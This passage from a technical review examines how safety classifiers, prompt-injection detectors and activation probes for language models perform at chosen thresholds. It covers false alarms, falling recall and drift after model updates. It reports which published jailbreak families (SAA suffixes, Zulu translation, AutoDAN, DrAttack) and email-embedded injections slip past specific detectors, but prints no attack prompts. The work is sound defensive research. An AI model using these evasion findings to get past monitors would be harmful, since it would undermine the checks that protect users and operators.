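Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. MTK's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average recall across twelve jailbreak families also fell, from 0.965 to 0.570 on Llama-2 and from 0.933 to 0.742 on Llama-3. Much of the high recall at the Dolly thresholds had come from flagging far more prompts of every kind.

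The averages hide large differences between families. The table shows MTK's recall after the reset, with AUROC in brackets. SAA adds a template and an optimised suffix to a harmful request, the Zulu attack translates the request into Zulu, and AutoDAN uses jailbreak templates evolved by a program.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.114 (0.942) | 0.002 (0.918) | 1.000 (0.981) | 0.026 (0.850) |
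| Zulu | 0.034 (0.902) | 0.752 (0.975) | 0.688 (0.958) | 0.108 (0.866) |
| AutoDAN | 0.936 (0.969) | 0.956 (0.984) | 0.108 (0.925) | 0.744 (0.961) |
| DrAttack | 0.584 (0.922) | 0.862 (0.960) | 0.124 (0.928) | 0.788 (0.957) |

A classifier can have an AUROC of 0.942 and a recall of 0.114 because AUROC averages over every benign prompt. If each SAA prompt scored just above 94% of benign prompts, the AUROC would be 0.94, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of benign prompts would catch no SAA prompts. Llama-2 comes close to this case because its recall on the SAA family jumped from 0.114 to 1.000 as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. If the benign and SAA scores had followed normal distributions of equal width with the same AUROC, recall at an FPR of 5.4% would have been about 0.73.

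The original SAA prompts all make the same harmful request, so the researchers repeated the test with 850 different requests. Recall barely changed, at 0.112 on Llama-2 and 0.007 on Llama-3. Removing the SAA suffix raised it to 0.935 and 0.969. The suffix therefore lowers the detector's scores, even though nobody designed it to evade this detector.

Detectors other than MTK had these gaps too. Of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a recall below 0.20. Without SAA, 9 still did.

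Tightening the FPR budget to 1% made recall much worse. The best mean recall for any internal detector was 0.416, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK on the same model had the highest mean AUROC, 0.962, but a mean recall of only 0.174. Recall for SAA on Mistral fell from 1.000 to 0.002.

A low recall at a strict threshold can also come from poor ranking. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.090, so it scored nearly all of those attacks below most benign prompts, and no reasonable threshold would help. The perplexity baseline caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at a 1% budget, because the suffixes are unusual text. The baseline's mean recall over all families was at most 0.171 at that budget, so it would be useful only alongside another detector.

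Adding examples of a missed attack to the detector's reference data can help, but the effect on other attacks is hard to predict. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA, reset the threshold and averaged the results over three reference sets. On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.002 to 1.000, while mean recall on the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, recall on SAA fell from 0.438 to 0.324, and mean recall on the others fell from 0.472 to 0.095. Redrawing the reference prompts at random could move Mistral's recall on SAA anywhere from 0 to 1, so the 1.000 in the table above is partly due to chance.

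These recall figures measure the share of attack prompts flagged, not the harm prevented, since many jailbreak attempts don't work. The tests used published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors. Attackers who could test prompts against a detector would probably find more prompts that it misses.

### Missed attacks with very low scores

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested what happens when an operator sets a threshold once and never changes it. The three prompt-injection detectors tested were ProtectAI-v2 and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each threshold was the 99th percentile of the detector's scores on 399 clean benign prompts, which gave very low values of 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021.

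Biswas then applied the thresholds to other kinds of text, including indirect attacks, which were instructions placed at the end of an email or a table. Some inserted scams or misinformation, and others diverted the model from its task, for instance by making it answer in emoji or code. Each cell in the results table shows the share of attacks missed, followed by the false positive rate (FPR).

| Text | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Prompt-Guard-2 22M |
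|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (source of the thresholds) | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
| Indirect, harmful content | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
| Indirect, hijacked task | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |
| Harmless prompts with trigger words | none / 46.0% | none / 19.2% | none / 13.0% |

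Both kinds of drift appear in this table. The miss rate ranges from 1% to 97%, and the FPR reaches 46% at thresholds meant to give 1%. The detectors also missed more than half of the direct injections, where the benign prompts hadn't changed.

The study's main new measure is *severity*, which is 1 minus the score, averaged over the attacks that a detector missed. It is close to 1 when the missed attacks scored near zero. Severity was between 0.990 and 0.999 wherever there were enough misses to estimate it.

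The high severity follows largely from the low thresholds. A missed attack scores below t, so severity can't be lower than 1 − t. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2, with t = 0.004, it must exceed 0.996 for any detector. As Biswas acknowledges, a better test is how far below the threshold the missed attacks scored. The average score for each group of misses was between a half and a thirtieth of the threshold, or about 0.7 to 3.4 logits below it, so some groups were much closer to the threshold than a severity of 0.998 suggests.

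Whether a lower threshold is a useful way to recover missed attacks depends on how many harmless documents score in the same range. At a threshold of 0.028, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of harmless documents but missed 69.3% of hijacking attacks. Flagging the same share of all documents at random would have missed only 60.3% of the attacks. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless documents.

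Resetting the threshold on those documents doesn't solve the problem either. To bring the FPR back to 1%, ProtectAI-v2 needed a threshold of almost exactly 1, where it missed 99.3% of the hijacking attacks. After the same reset, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 96.0% and the smaller one missed all of them. Their AUROCs on these attacks were between 0.42 and 0.63, so they failed mainly because they didn't reliably score attacks higher than benign inputs.

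ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded hijacking instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. The surrounding document seems to cause part of this drop. In a separate test, instructions surrounded by 600 characters of ordinary text scored 0.007, while the same instructions with 600 characters of meaningless padding scored 0.600, so the added length can't explain the drop.

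Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model used as a judge, gave a different result. Its AUROC on the hijacking attacks was 0.909, but it missed 80.5% of them at its frozen threshold. Its FPR on the harmless documents was only 0.1%, below the operator's 1% limit, so lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed attacks without exceeding that limit. Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong. That may be too optimistic, since *Beyond AUROC* found many cases where recall was very low at an FPR of 1% despite an AUROC above 0.9.

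Some services send prompts with middling scores to a slower check. Biswas points out that this wouldn't catch attacks that score as low as ordinary benign prompts. When Biswas ran the indirect injections on two chat models, about 40% of them worked, and the ones the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught.

### Which benign prompts get the false alarms

Even among difficult benign prompts, the choice of which ones to use affects which users get false alarms. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested probes on 15 chat models with two kinds of harmless prompt:

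- 236 prompts had alarming wording, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".
- 300 prompts put a harmless question inside a jailbreak-style wrapper, such as a fictitious system upgrade.

The researchers set each threshold so that the monitor flagged as many benign prompts as the chat model refused, typically about 4%. They then compared the share of harmful prompts that the monitor caught with the share that the model refused. The table shows the median difference in percentage points.

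| Benign prompts used to set the threshold | Linear probe | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording only | +47 | +3 |
| Jailbreak-style wrappers only | −8 | +6 |
| Both kinds | −2 | +7 |

With the threshold set on harmless prompts with alarming wording, the probe appears far better than the model's own refusals, but it also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak-style wrappers, compared with the 4% that the model refused. Resetting the threshold had moved the false alarms from one group of harmless prompts to another. Llama Guard 3's results changed much less, so the choice of harmless prompts matters more for some classifiers than for others.

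The probe's training data probably explains much of this. Its harmless examples included many prompts with alarming wording, so it gave new prompts of that kind low scores, which led to a low threshold. This resembles what happened to MTK with Dolly. But a text-embedding classifier trained on the same examples gained only 3 points, so the information in the activations must also have contributed.

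An overall FPR can hide the effect. If 1% of benign prompts used jailbreak-style wrappers and the rest had alarming wording, the overall FPR would be about 4.6%, close to the target, even though the classifier would block most of the wrapped prompts.

Easy benign prompts make recall look even better. With the threshold set on plainly worded prompts, the probe flagged 79% of the jailbreak prompts that the chat model had answered. This is not strong evidence that the probe resists jailbreaks, because at the same threshold it flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, so it was mostly reacting to the rewording. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend setting thresholds on difficult benign prompts. The exact figures are uncertain, because only about 24 flagged prompts determined each threshold when they used both kinds, and fewer when they used one. But a 47-point difference is too large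 to be explained by this uncertainty, and the gain was clear in 14 of the 15 models.

### Setting the threshold on representative prompts

The most direct remedy is to set the threshold on prompts from the service's own users. If that isn't possible, prompts from a similar service are a reasonable substitute. In *Beyond AUROC*, thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and thresholds set on WildChat worked better on ToxicChat than Dolly thresholds did, although neither transferred exactly.

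A threshold chosen on prompts that look representative can still fail on new ones. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* describes a text-comparison guardrail with a threshold that raised no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On 192 new replies from each model, written from different templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. Zero false alarms in 192 replies implies with 95% confidence that the FPR is below about 1.6%, but only for replies of the same kind. The stricter threshold had also reduced recall for one model from 11 of 19 real problems to 1 of 19, without keeping the FPR that low on the new replies.

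A formal guarantee has the same limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) set thresholds for probes that monitor AI agents, using the stricter kind of guarantee at 95% confidence. On one benchmark, thresholds meant for a false-alarm rate of 10% gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

The data used to set a threshold should also match the unit the operator cares about, such as a message or a conversation. If a filter checks ten messages in a harmless conversation and has a 5% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others, it will flag at least one message in 40% of such conversations. A shift to longer conversations can therefore multiply the number of users affected, even if the FPR per message stays at 5%. An operator who wants to limit false positives per conversation should take the highest score in each conversation and set the threshold on those scores.

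Better benign data does not restore recall when harmful prompts change. It can even lower recall, as it did for MTK, where recall fell from 0.965 to 0.570. With better data, though, the operator has an accurate FPR and can see how much recall the detector provides at that rate.

### A threshold for each category

Separate thresholds can help when a classifier ranks prompts well within each category but scores some categories higher than others. Sadhu and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for their probe, which could score prompts the same way in all 20 areas but use a different threshold in each. The spread of thresholds that *Gate AI* reports is a quick check on whether a single threshold is adequate, although thresholds for small categories will vary somewhat by chance.

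Each category needs enough data to set its own threshold. By the formula for the stricter guarantee, 20 categories, each with an FPR limit of 1% and a 5% risk of exceeding it, would need at least 299 benign prompts each, or 5,980 in total. Even then, the chance that at least one category exceeds its limit could be as high as 64%. Reducing that combined risk to 5% would take about 597 prompts per category, or nearly 12,000 in total. Gao had this problem with a benchmark that had only 23 independent benign cases for setting the threshold. These were too few to support even a 10% limit, so the monitor had to abstain.

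With less data, the operator can keep one threshold and report the FPR for each category. One category can have a high FPR even when the overall FPR is within its limit, so the operator may want a stricter overall target if one category gets most of the false alarms.

The filter must also identify the category before it applies the threshold. This is easy for a language or a known source, such as email, but harder for a topic. An attacker may be able to disguise a prompt so that it falls into the category with the highest threshold. Attack families can't usually serve as categories, because a filter that could reliably recognise an SAA prompt could block it without a threshold for that category. Where harmful and benign scores overlap completely, as they nearly did for ProtectAI-v2 on indirect attacks, no set of thresholds will separate them.

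### Rechecking on live traffic

An operator can detect a change in the FPR by tracking the share of prompts flagged, because when harm is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of prompts are harmful, recall is 0.60 and the FPR is 1%. The filter then flags 1.06% of all prompts. If the FPR doubles, that share rises to about 2.06%, which is easy to notice on a busy service. A wave of attacks could produce the same rise, so it helps to read a sample of the flagged prompts before changing the threshold.

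A fall in recall is much harder to detect. In the same example, if recall dropped to zero, the share of flagged prompts would fall only from 1.06% to 1.00%. At a recall of 0.60, a reviewer would have to read about 2,500 of the prompts that passed to find one missed attack. Reading only the prompts that scored just below the threshold would save time but miss attacks that scored close to zero, like many of those in *Confidently Wrong*.

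A detector's recall can decline within months. *JailbreaksOverTime* trained a detector on prompts from one month of 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, reduced the share missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Retraining a detector on its own labels works only while attacks change gradually, so that it still recognises most of the new ones. If it misses a completely new attack, it labels the attack as benign and trains on that mistake. To find such attacks, the researchers took the suspected jailbreak text out of a prompt, attached it to other questions known to be harmful, and checked whether the chatbot answered them. This method found some kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed, but it overlooked 4.1%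 of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1% and requires several extra chatbot responses for each prompt it checks.

The experiment also assumed that attackers weren't adapting their prompts to the detector. An operator who retrains the detector weekly would need to choose the threshold again each time, because retraining changes the scores of benign prompts as well.

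## Whether a threshold holds after a model update

A probe's threshold can stop working even if users keep sending the same prompts, because the activations the probe takes as input change when the developer replaces the chatbot's language model. If nobody retrains the probe, it applies its old weights to the new model's activations, and the old threshold may flag a different share of prompts. Replacing the chatbot's model doesn't affect a guard model that takes only text as input, but the guard's scores can also shift when its developer updates the guard itself.

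In the Gaussian classifier, benign prompts have a mean score of 0 and harmful prompts have a mean score of 2. Suppose an update raises all scores by 0.5 or lowers them all by 0.5, and the operator leaves the threshold at 2.33.

| Scores | AUROC | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.92 | 1.0% | 0.37 |
| All 0.5 higher | 0.92 | 3.4% | 0.57 |
| All 0.5 lower | 0.92 | 0.24% | 0.20 |

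When the scores rise, recall improves by 20 points, but AUROC again stays the same, so the classifier is no better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. The operator could have had the same recall and FPR before the update by lowering the threshold to 1.83.

### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim measured this effect on 16 updates of public language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the old model, set a threshold for an FPR of 1%, and applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, which gave 18 combinations of update and dataset, or *cells*.

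Each cell's result is an average over five probes, each trained on a different random 80% of the same 4,000 prompts, and over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into a part that sets the threshold and a part that tests it. The repeated splits matter because in half of the cells the threshold-setting part had only 1,000 prompts, so a 1% threshold depended on about ten of them.

The false positive rate (FPR) at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cells and at least halved in one. The table shows six of the cells. The FPR ratio is the FPR after the update divided by the FPR before it. Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix are collections of labelled prompts.

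| Update | Dataset | FPR ratio, 1% target | FPR ratio, 5% target | Recall at 1% target, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 5.2 | 0.396, 0.791 | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 0.413, 0.681 | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.420, 0.570 | 0.916, 0.916 |
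| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.371, 0.427 | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, a late training step | WildGuardMix | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.829, 0.837 | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 0.11 | 0.738, 0.365 | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from the separate divisions.) AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that cell, and it changed no more than that in any other cell. Some of the other FPR increases are less certain, because in four of the ten cells where the FPR doubled on average, the ratio was below 2 in a sizable share of the divisions.

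Recall rose in all ten of those cells, so an operator who checked only recall would think the update had helped. In the last row, by contrast, the FPR fell to about a twentieth of its old value and recall halved. A drop in recall is probably harder to notice in a live service than a rise in FPR, since users complain about wrongly blocked questions but have no reason to report a harmful request that got through.

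A change of hardware doesn't explain shifts this large. When Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of GPU, the FPR ratio stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029 at all 17 layers they examined.

### Which updates move the threshold

Shire and Kim ran the study in two phases of nine cells each. In the first phase, the FPR at least doubled in eight cells. In the second, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Most first-phase updates turned a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an instruct model, which has learned to follow instructions. Most second-phase updates started from an instruct model. This difference might suggest that instruct models are safer to update.

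The study can't establish this, because the input format and the mix of data also differed between the two phases. The first phase gave both models the raw prompt, while the second put prompts for instruct models into a chat template, which marks where a user's message begins and ends.

The effect of an update on FPR also depends on which activations the probe uses. The main second-phase probes averaged activations over the user's message, but Shire and Kim also tried probes that used only the last position of the formatted prompt. For the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the FPR ratio was 2.25 with averaged activations and 0.50 with the last position. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratios were 1.03 and 0.24, respectively. The two kinds of probe sometimes used different layers, so position may not be the only cause. Still, an operator can't assume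 that an update that raises one probe's FPR will raise another's.

Thresholds held best in four late training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, two openly documented model families. At the 1% target, the FPR ratios for all four steps were between 0.78 and 1.06.

### Updates that also damage the ranking

AUROC barely changed in Shire and Kim's main results, and Tsatsos (2026) found much the same in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them to distilled versions, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning each base model on reasoning text from a stronger model. On XSTest, the AUROC of the transferred probes changed by −0.011 to +0.010.

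Tsatsos concludes from such results that people can reuse the probes on the new models. That is reasonable for the ranking but not for the threshold. At their default threshold, the four base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) reports much more damage to the ranking. The updates included quantization and LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. LoRA lowered a frozen probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, compared with about 2% for quantization alone. Across all the updates, probes for harmful prompts lost a median of 10 points of recall at a 1% FPR. Duan didn't measure the FPR at the old threshold, so the study doesn't show how many extra false alarms an operator would have had.

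The two studies used different models, data and fine-tuning, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. It may be due to Duan's probes using only the last token of the prompt. In Shire and Kim's last-position variant, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048, far more than in any of their main cells.

If the new model is unrelated to the old one, a probe can entirely lose its ability to rank inputs, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes for trivia tasks between a Llama and a Mistral model with the same number of layers and activations per layer. The average AUROC was 0.48, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.97 for probes used on the model that supplied their training data.

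### A 1% target and a 5% target

The FPR at least doubled in 10 of Shire and Kim's 18 cells with a 1% target, but in only 5 with a 5% target. It at least halved in one cell, which was the same at both targets. In the five cells where the FPR doubled only at the 1% target, it rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2 at that target and 1.6 to 1.8 at the 5% target, which is below the factor of two that counts as damage.

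In the Gaussian example, adding 0.5 to every score also increases the FPR by a smaller factor at the looser target, 2.5 at a 5% target compared with 3.4 at a 1% target. This happens because the density of benign scores falls more steeply, relative to its height, farther out in the tail.

But a smaller ratio can still mean more false alarms. In the same example, the FPR rises by 2.4 percentage points at the 1% target and by 7.6 points at the 5% target. An operator whose reviewers can handle only a fixed number of flags would find the second change worse.

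Shire and Kim also tested whether the updated model's FPR missed its target by more than the old model's FPR typically did through sampling error. Of the seven updates on Aegis 2.0, two failed this test at the 1% target and six at the 5% target. Sampling error is smaller at 5%, because about 50 prompts determine the threshold instead of 10, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. After an update, the operator therefore needs to measure the FPR at the target the service uses.

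### Why the mean and spread explain most of the change

Shire and Kim describe the effect of an update with a *two-moment model*, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the values after it. The model replaces each old benign score x with

x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

This moves the whole distribution to its new mean and stretches or squeezes it to its new width, but keeps its shape. The modelled FPR is the share of these adjusted scores that are at least t. An adjusted score reaches t exactly when the old score satisfies

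x ≥ μ₀ + (t − μ₁) × σ₀ / σ₁

The update therefore has the same effect on the FPR as moving the threshold on the old scores. Suppose the update changes the Gaussian classifier's benign scores from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2. The old threshold of 2.33 then acts like a threshold of (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52 on the old scores, so the FPR is 6.4%. The shift alone would give 3.4%, and the wider spread alone would give 2.6%.

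The researchers tested the model by comparing its predicted FPR ratio with the measured one and counting how often the two agreed to within a factor of 1.5. This test has more cells than the original 18 because it includes probes at many layers of each language model. A cell counts as "moved" if its FPR changed by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Cells | Shift and spread | Shift only |
|---|---|---|
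| First phase, moved | 103 of 120 | 32 of 120 |
| Second phase, all | 57 of 63 | 46 of 63 |
| Second phase, moved | 17 of 22 | 9 of 22 |

The second-phase result for all 63 cells is the strongest evidence, because Shire and Kim wrote down their predictions before computing any test scores. But it slightly overstates the model's accuracy, since most of those cells hardly moved and were easy to get right. In the cells that did move, the change in spread clearly matters. The model can explain a change only after the fact, because it needs the mean and standard deviation of the new scores.

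Two numbers are usually enough because a linear probe reduces thousands of activations to one weighted sum. An update can move the activations in any direction, but the score changes only if they move along the direction defined by the probe's weights. If the update moves most benign prompts by a similar amount in that direction, their scores shift together. If it makes their activations vary more in that direction, their scores spread out. Two numbers are not enough when the shape of the score distribution changes, for example when the scores of a few benign prompts rise much more than the rest.

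An experiment by Shire and Kim suggests why some updates shift the FPR more than others. They fine-tuned the same Mistral model separately on Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains safety training data. After 25 training steps, the FPR at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF. Fine-tuning on the safety data moved the activations of benign prompts farther, and more of that movement was towards the probe's harmful side.

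The average error over the layers was largest after 25 steps of fine-tuning for both datasets, and smaller after 100 and 400, so an operator shouldn't assume that a brief fine-tuning run is harmless. The evidence is limited because there was only one training run for each dataset.

### Checking the threshold without new labels

Measures of how much a model has changed internally are a poor guide to whether a threshold still works. In Tsatsos's distilled models, AUROC barely changed even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. In the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of similarity between the two models' activations was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, but the FPR tripled.

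Shire and Kim's alternative uses the benign prompts that originally set the threshold. The operator runs them through the new model, computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and estimates the FPR ratio as

estimated ratio = (1 − Φ((t − μ₁) / σ₁)) / (1 − Φ((t − μ₀) / σ₀))

The formula assumes that the scores are normally distributed both before and after the update. In the example, with a new mean of 0.5 and a new standard deviation of 1.2, the estimated ratio is 6.4% / 1%, or 6.4. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It is label-free in that the operator needs no new labels, only the stored prompts, which are already known to be benign.

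The researchers tried this check and three others on 156 first-phase cells covering many layers. In an average of about 103 of them, the measured false positive rate had at least doubled or halved. The AUROC rule, which uses two of Duan's criteria, raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70.

| Check | Damaged cells caught | Undamaged cells passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
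| Estimated FPR ratio | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts at or above t | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule misses nearly all the damage because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new score distributions, so it also flags many changes that hardly affect the FPR.

Counting how many stored prompts the new model would flag works about as well as the formula and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. With 200 stored prompts and a 1% target, however, the count depends on only about two prompts at or above the old threshold, whereas the formula's mean and standard deviation use all 200. Shire and Kim found that the formula distinguished damaged from undamaged cells better than counting did at that sample size. Counting is sufficient for an operator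 with several thousand prompts.

The three checks that use only benign prompts cannot detect a fall in recall if the benign scores stay the same. To detect one, the operator also needs to run labelled harmful prompts through the new model. The old test set is enough if it still resembles the attacks the service receives.

### Resetting the threshold

If the FPR has moved, the operator can keep the same probe and reset the threshold by applying the original rule to the new scores of the stored benign prompts. For a 1% target and 1,000 prompts, the new threshold would flag ten of them. In the nine first-phase cells, resetting the threshold brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

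A reset doesn't guarantee the old recall. The table shows recall for the Mistral-7B base-to-instruct update, which had the largest rise in FPR.

| Dataset | Old model | New model, old threshold | New model, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.396 | 0.791 | 0.351 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.713 | 0.894 | 0.626 |

After the threshold was reset to bring the FPR back to 1%, the probe caught fewer harmful prompts than it had before the update. In the other seven cells, recall after the reset was close to its old value or higher. If the loss of recall is too large, the operator has to retrain the probe or accept a higher FPR.

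A single reset is also less exact than those averages suggest, because it has the same sampling error as any threshold set on 1,000 prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many benign prompts an operator needs:

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

where p is the target FPR and r is the acceptable relative error. Keeping a 1% FPR between 0.5% and 1.5% takes about 1,600 prompts, and keeping it between 0.9% and 1.1% takes about 40,000. The rule is based on a 95% interval.

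The stored prompts must also resemble the service's current traffic, and an average over them can hide a problem in one group. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the FPR on WildGuardMix was 1.17 times its old value, but the probe flagged 2.18 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts, which are innocent questions about dangerous-sounding subjects. An operator who checked only the overall FPR would have left the threshold alone, and users asking such questions would have had about twice as many refusals. It is therefore worth storing some difficult benign prompts and reporting their FPR separately.

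### Other repairs

Some repairs change the probe's input and leave the threshold alone. Duan fitted a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, using unlabelled prompts run through both. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, or brought AUROC back above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim tried two versions of the map and found that neither reliably restored the FPR. The FPR at the old threshold was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one version and in 13 of 27 with the other. An operator who uses such a map to repair the ranking still has to check the threshold.

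A simpler repair is to update the mean and standard deviation that the probe uses to put each activation on a common scale. This worked fairly well when half the prompts used to compute the new values were harmful, as in the probe's training data. With ordinary traffic, of which 1% was harmful, the FPR was 5 to 24 times its target. The probe scores each prompt relative to an average, and the average in training was halfway between benign and harmful. Replacing it with an average of almost entirely benign prompts makes each benign prompt score as more harmful.

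Keeping the share of all traffic that the probe flags constant requires no stored prompts with known labels, but it works only while the harmful share of traffic stays the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5% between the old and new samples, the FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target and recall fell to between 0.20 and 0.32. The extra harmful prompts took up most of the fixed number of flags, which pushed the threshold up even though the service needed to flag more prompts.

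Customers of a hosted classifier, such as OpenAI's moderation service, can't control when its model changes. That service is free, so a customer can regularly resubmit a stored set of benign prompts and count how many reach the threshold.

The developer can also do this work for its customers. Berlin, at Cisco, proposes converting each release's raw scores to a scale with fixed false-positive rates (FPRs), using that release's scores on benign data. A customer's threshold on that scale would then keep roughly the same FPR, even though the raw score behind it changes. In a test on credit-card fraud, a threshold meant for an FPR of 1% gave 1.02% on new legitimate transactions. The test used a single model, so it doesn't show how well the conversion holds across releases. Recall can still change between releases, and Berlin recommends comparing it at the same FPR.

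## One score for stricter and looser policies

Operators also move thresholds on purpose, because services differ in what they allow. A homework helper for children might block any talk of robbery, while a tool for crime writers might block only requests for usable instructions. Running one classifier for both would be convenient, with a low threshold for the homework helper and a high one for the writing tool.

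Changing the policy changes the labels as well as the threshold. A prompt that counts as harmful under the strict policy can count as benign under the loose one, so recall and FPR are computed over different groups of prompts. For one score to work under both policies, it has to rank prompts by severity, since separating harmful prompts from benign ones under a single policy isn't enough.

Suppose that two guards score five prompts of rising severity:

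| Prompt | Severity | Guard X | Guard Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do burglar alarms work? | Benign | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Somebody ought to rob that awful shop | Low | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Is there a way past a shop's alarm? | Moderate | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| List the steps for disabling this model of alarm | High | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Plan the whole robbery, with tools and a buyer for the goods | Extreme | 0.95 | 0.99 |

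Guard X can enforce three policies without an error, using thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Guard Y flags the same four prompts at every threshold above 0.05 and up to 0.99.

| Policy | Severities to flag | Guard X: threshold with no errors | Guard Y: FPR at t = 0.5 | Guard Y: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Low and above | 0.2 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Moderate | Moderate and above | 0.4 | 50% | 0.75 |
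| Loose | High and above | 0.6 | 67% | 0.67 |

Both guards are perfect under the strict policy, so a benchmark with only those labels would score them the same. Guard Y's FPR rises under the looser policies because it still flags prompts that those policies label benign. Since the labels depend on the policy, an operator who changes policy has to relabel the threshold-setting set before choosing a new threshold.

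### Probability of harm and severity

Guard Y's scores may even be calibrated. If the strict policy forbids all four of the higher prompts, 0.99 is a reasonable probability that each one breaks it, but it doesn't indicate how bad each prompt is.

Google's *Safety settings*, a documentation page for its Gemini models, illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, although many people would consider the second more severe. The Gemini filter blocks text based only on the probability that it is unsafe.

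The version for Google's cloud customers gives each reply a probability score and a severity score for each harm category. In an example from Google's *Safety and content filters*, a user asks for rude things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe, and the reply scores 0.72 for probability of harassment but only 0.31 for severity. By default, the filter blocks a reply if either score reaches the chosen level, so even the setting that blocks only "high" scores would stop a mild insult with a high probability score. Microsoft's filter uses severity more directly. It sorts content into four severity levels, from safe to high, and the operator picks the level at which it acts.

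A guard's probability usually contains some information about severity. People disagree more about mild prompts, so a guard trained on their labels tends to give those prompts middling scores, unless its scores are saturated. But a prompt can get a middling score because its wording is obscure or its language is unfamiliar. An operator who raises the threshold to let mild prompts through will also let through some disguised requests for serious harm.

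### FlexBench

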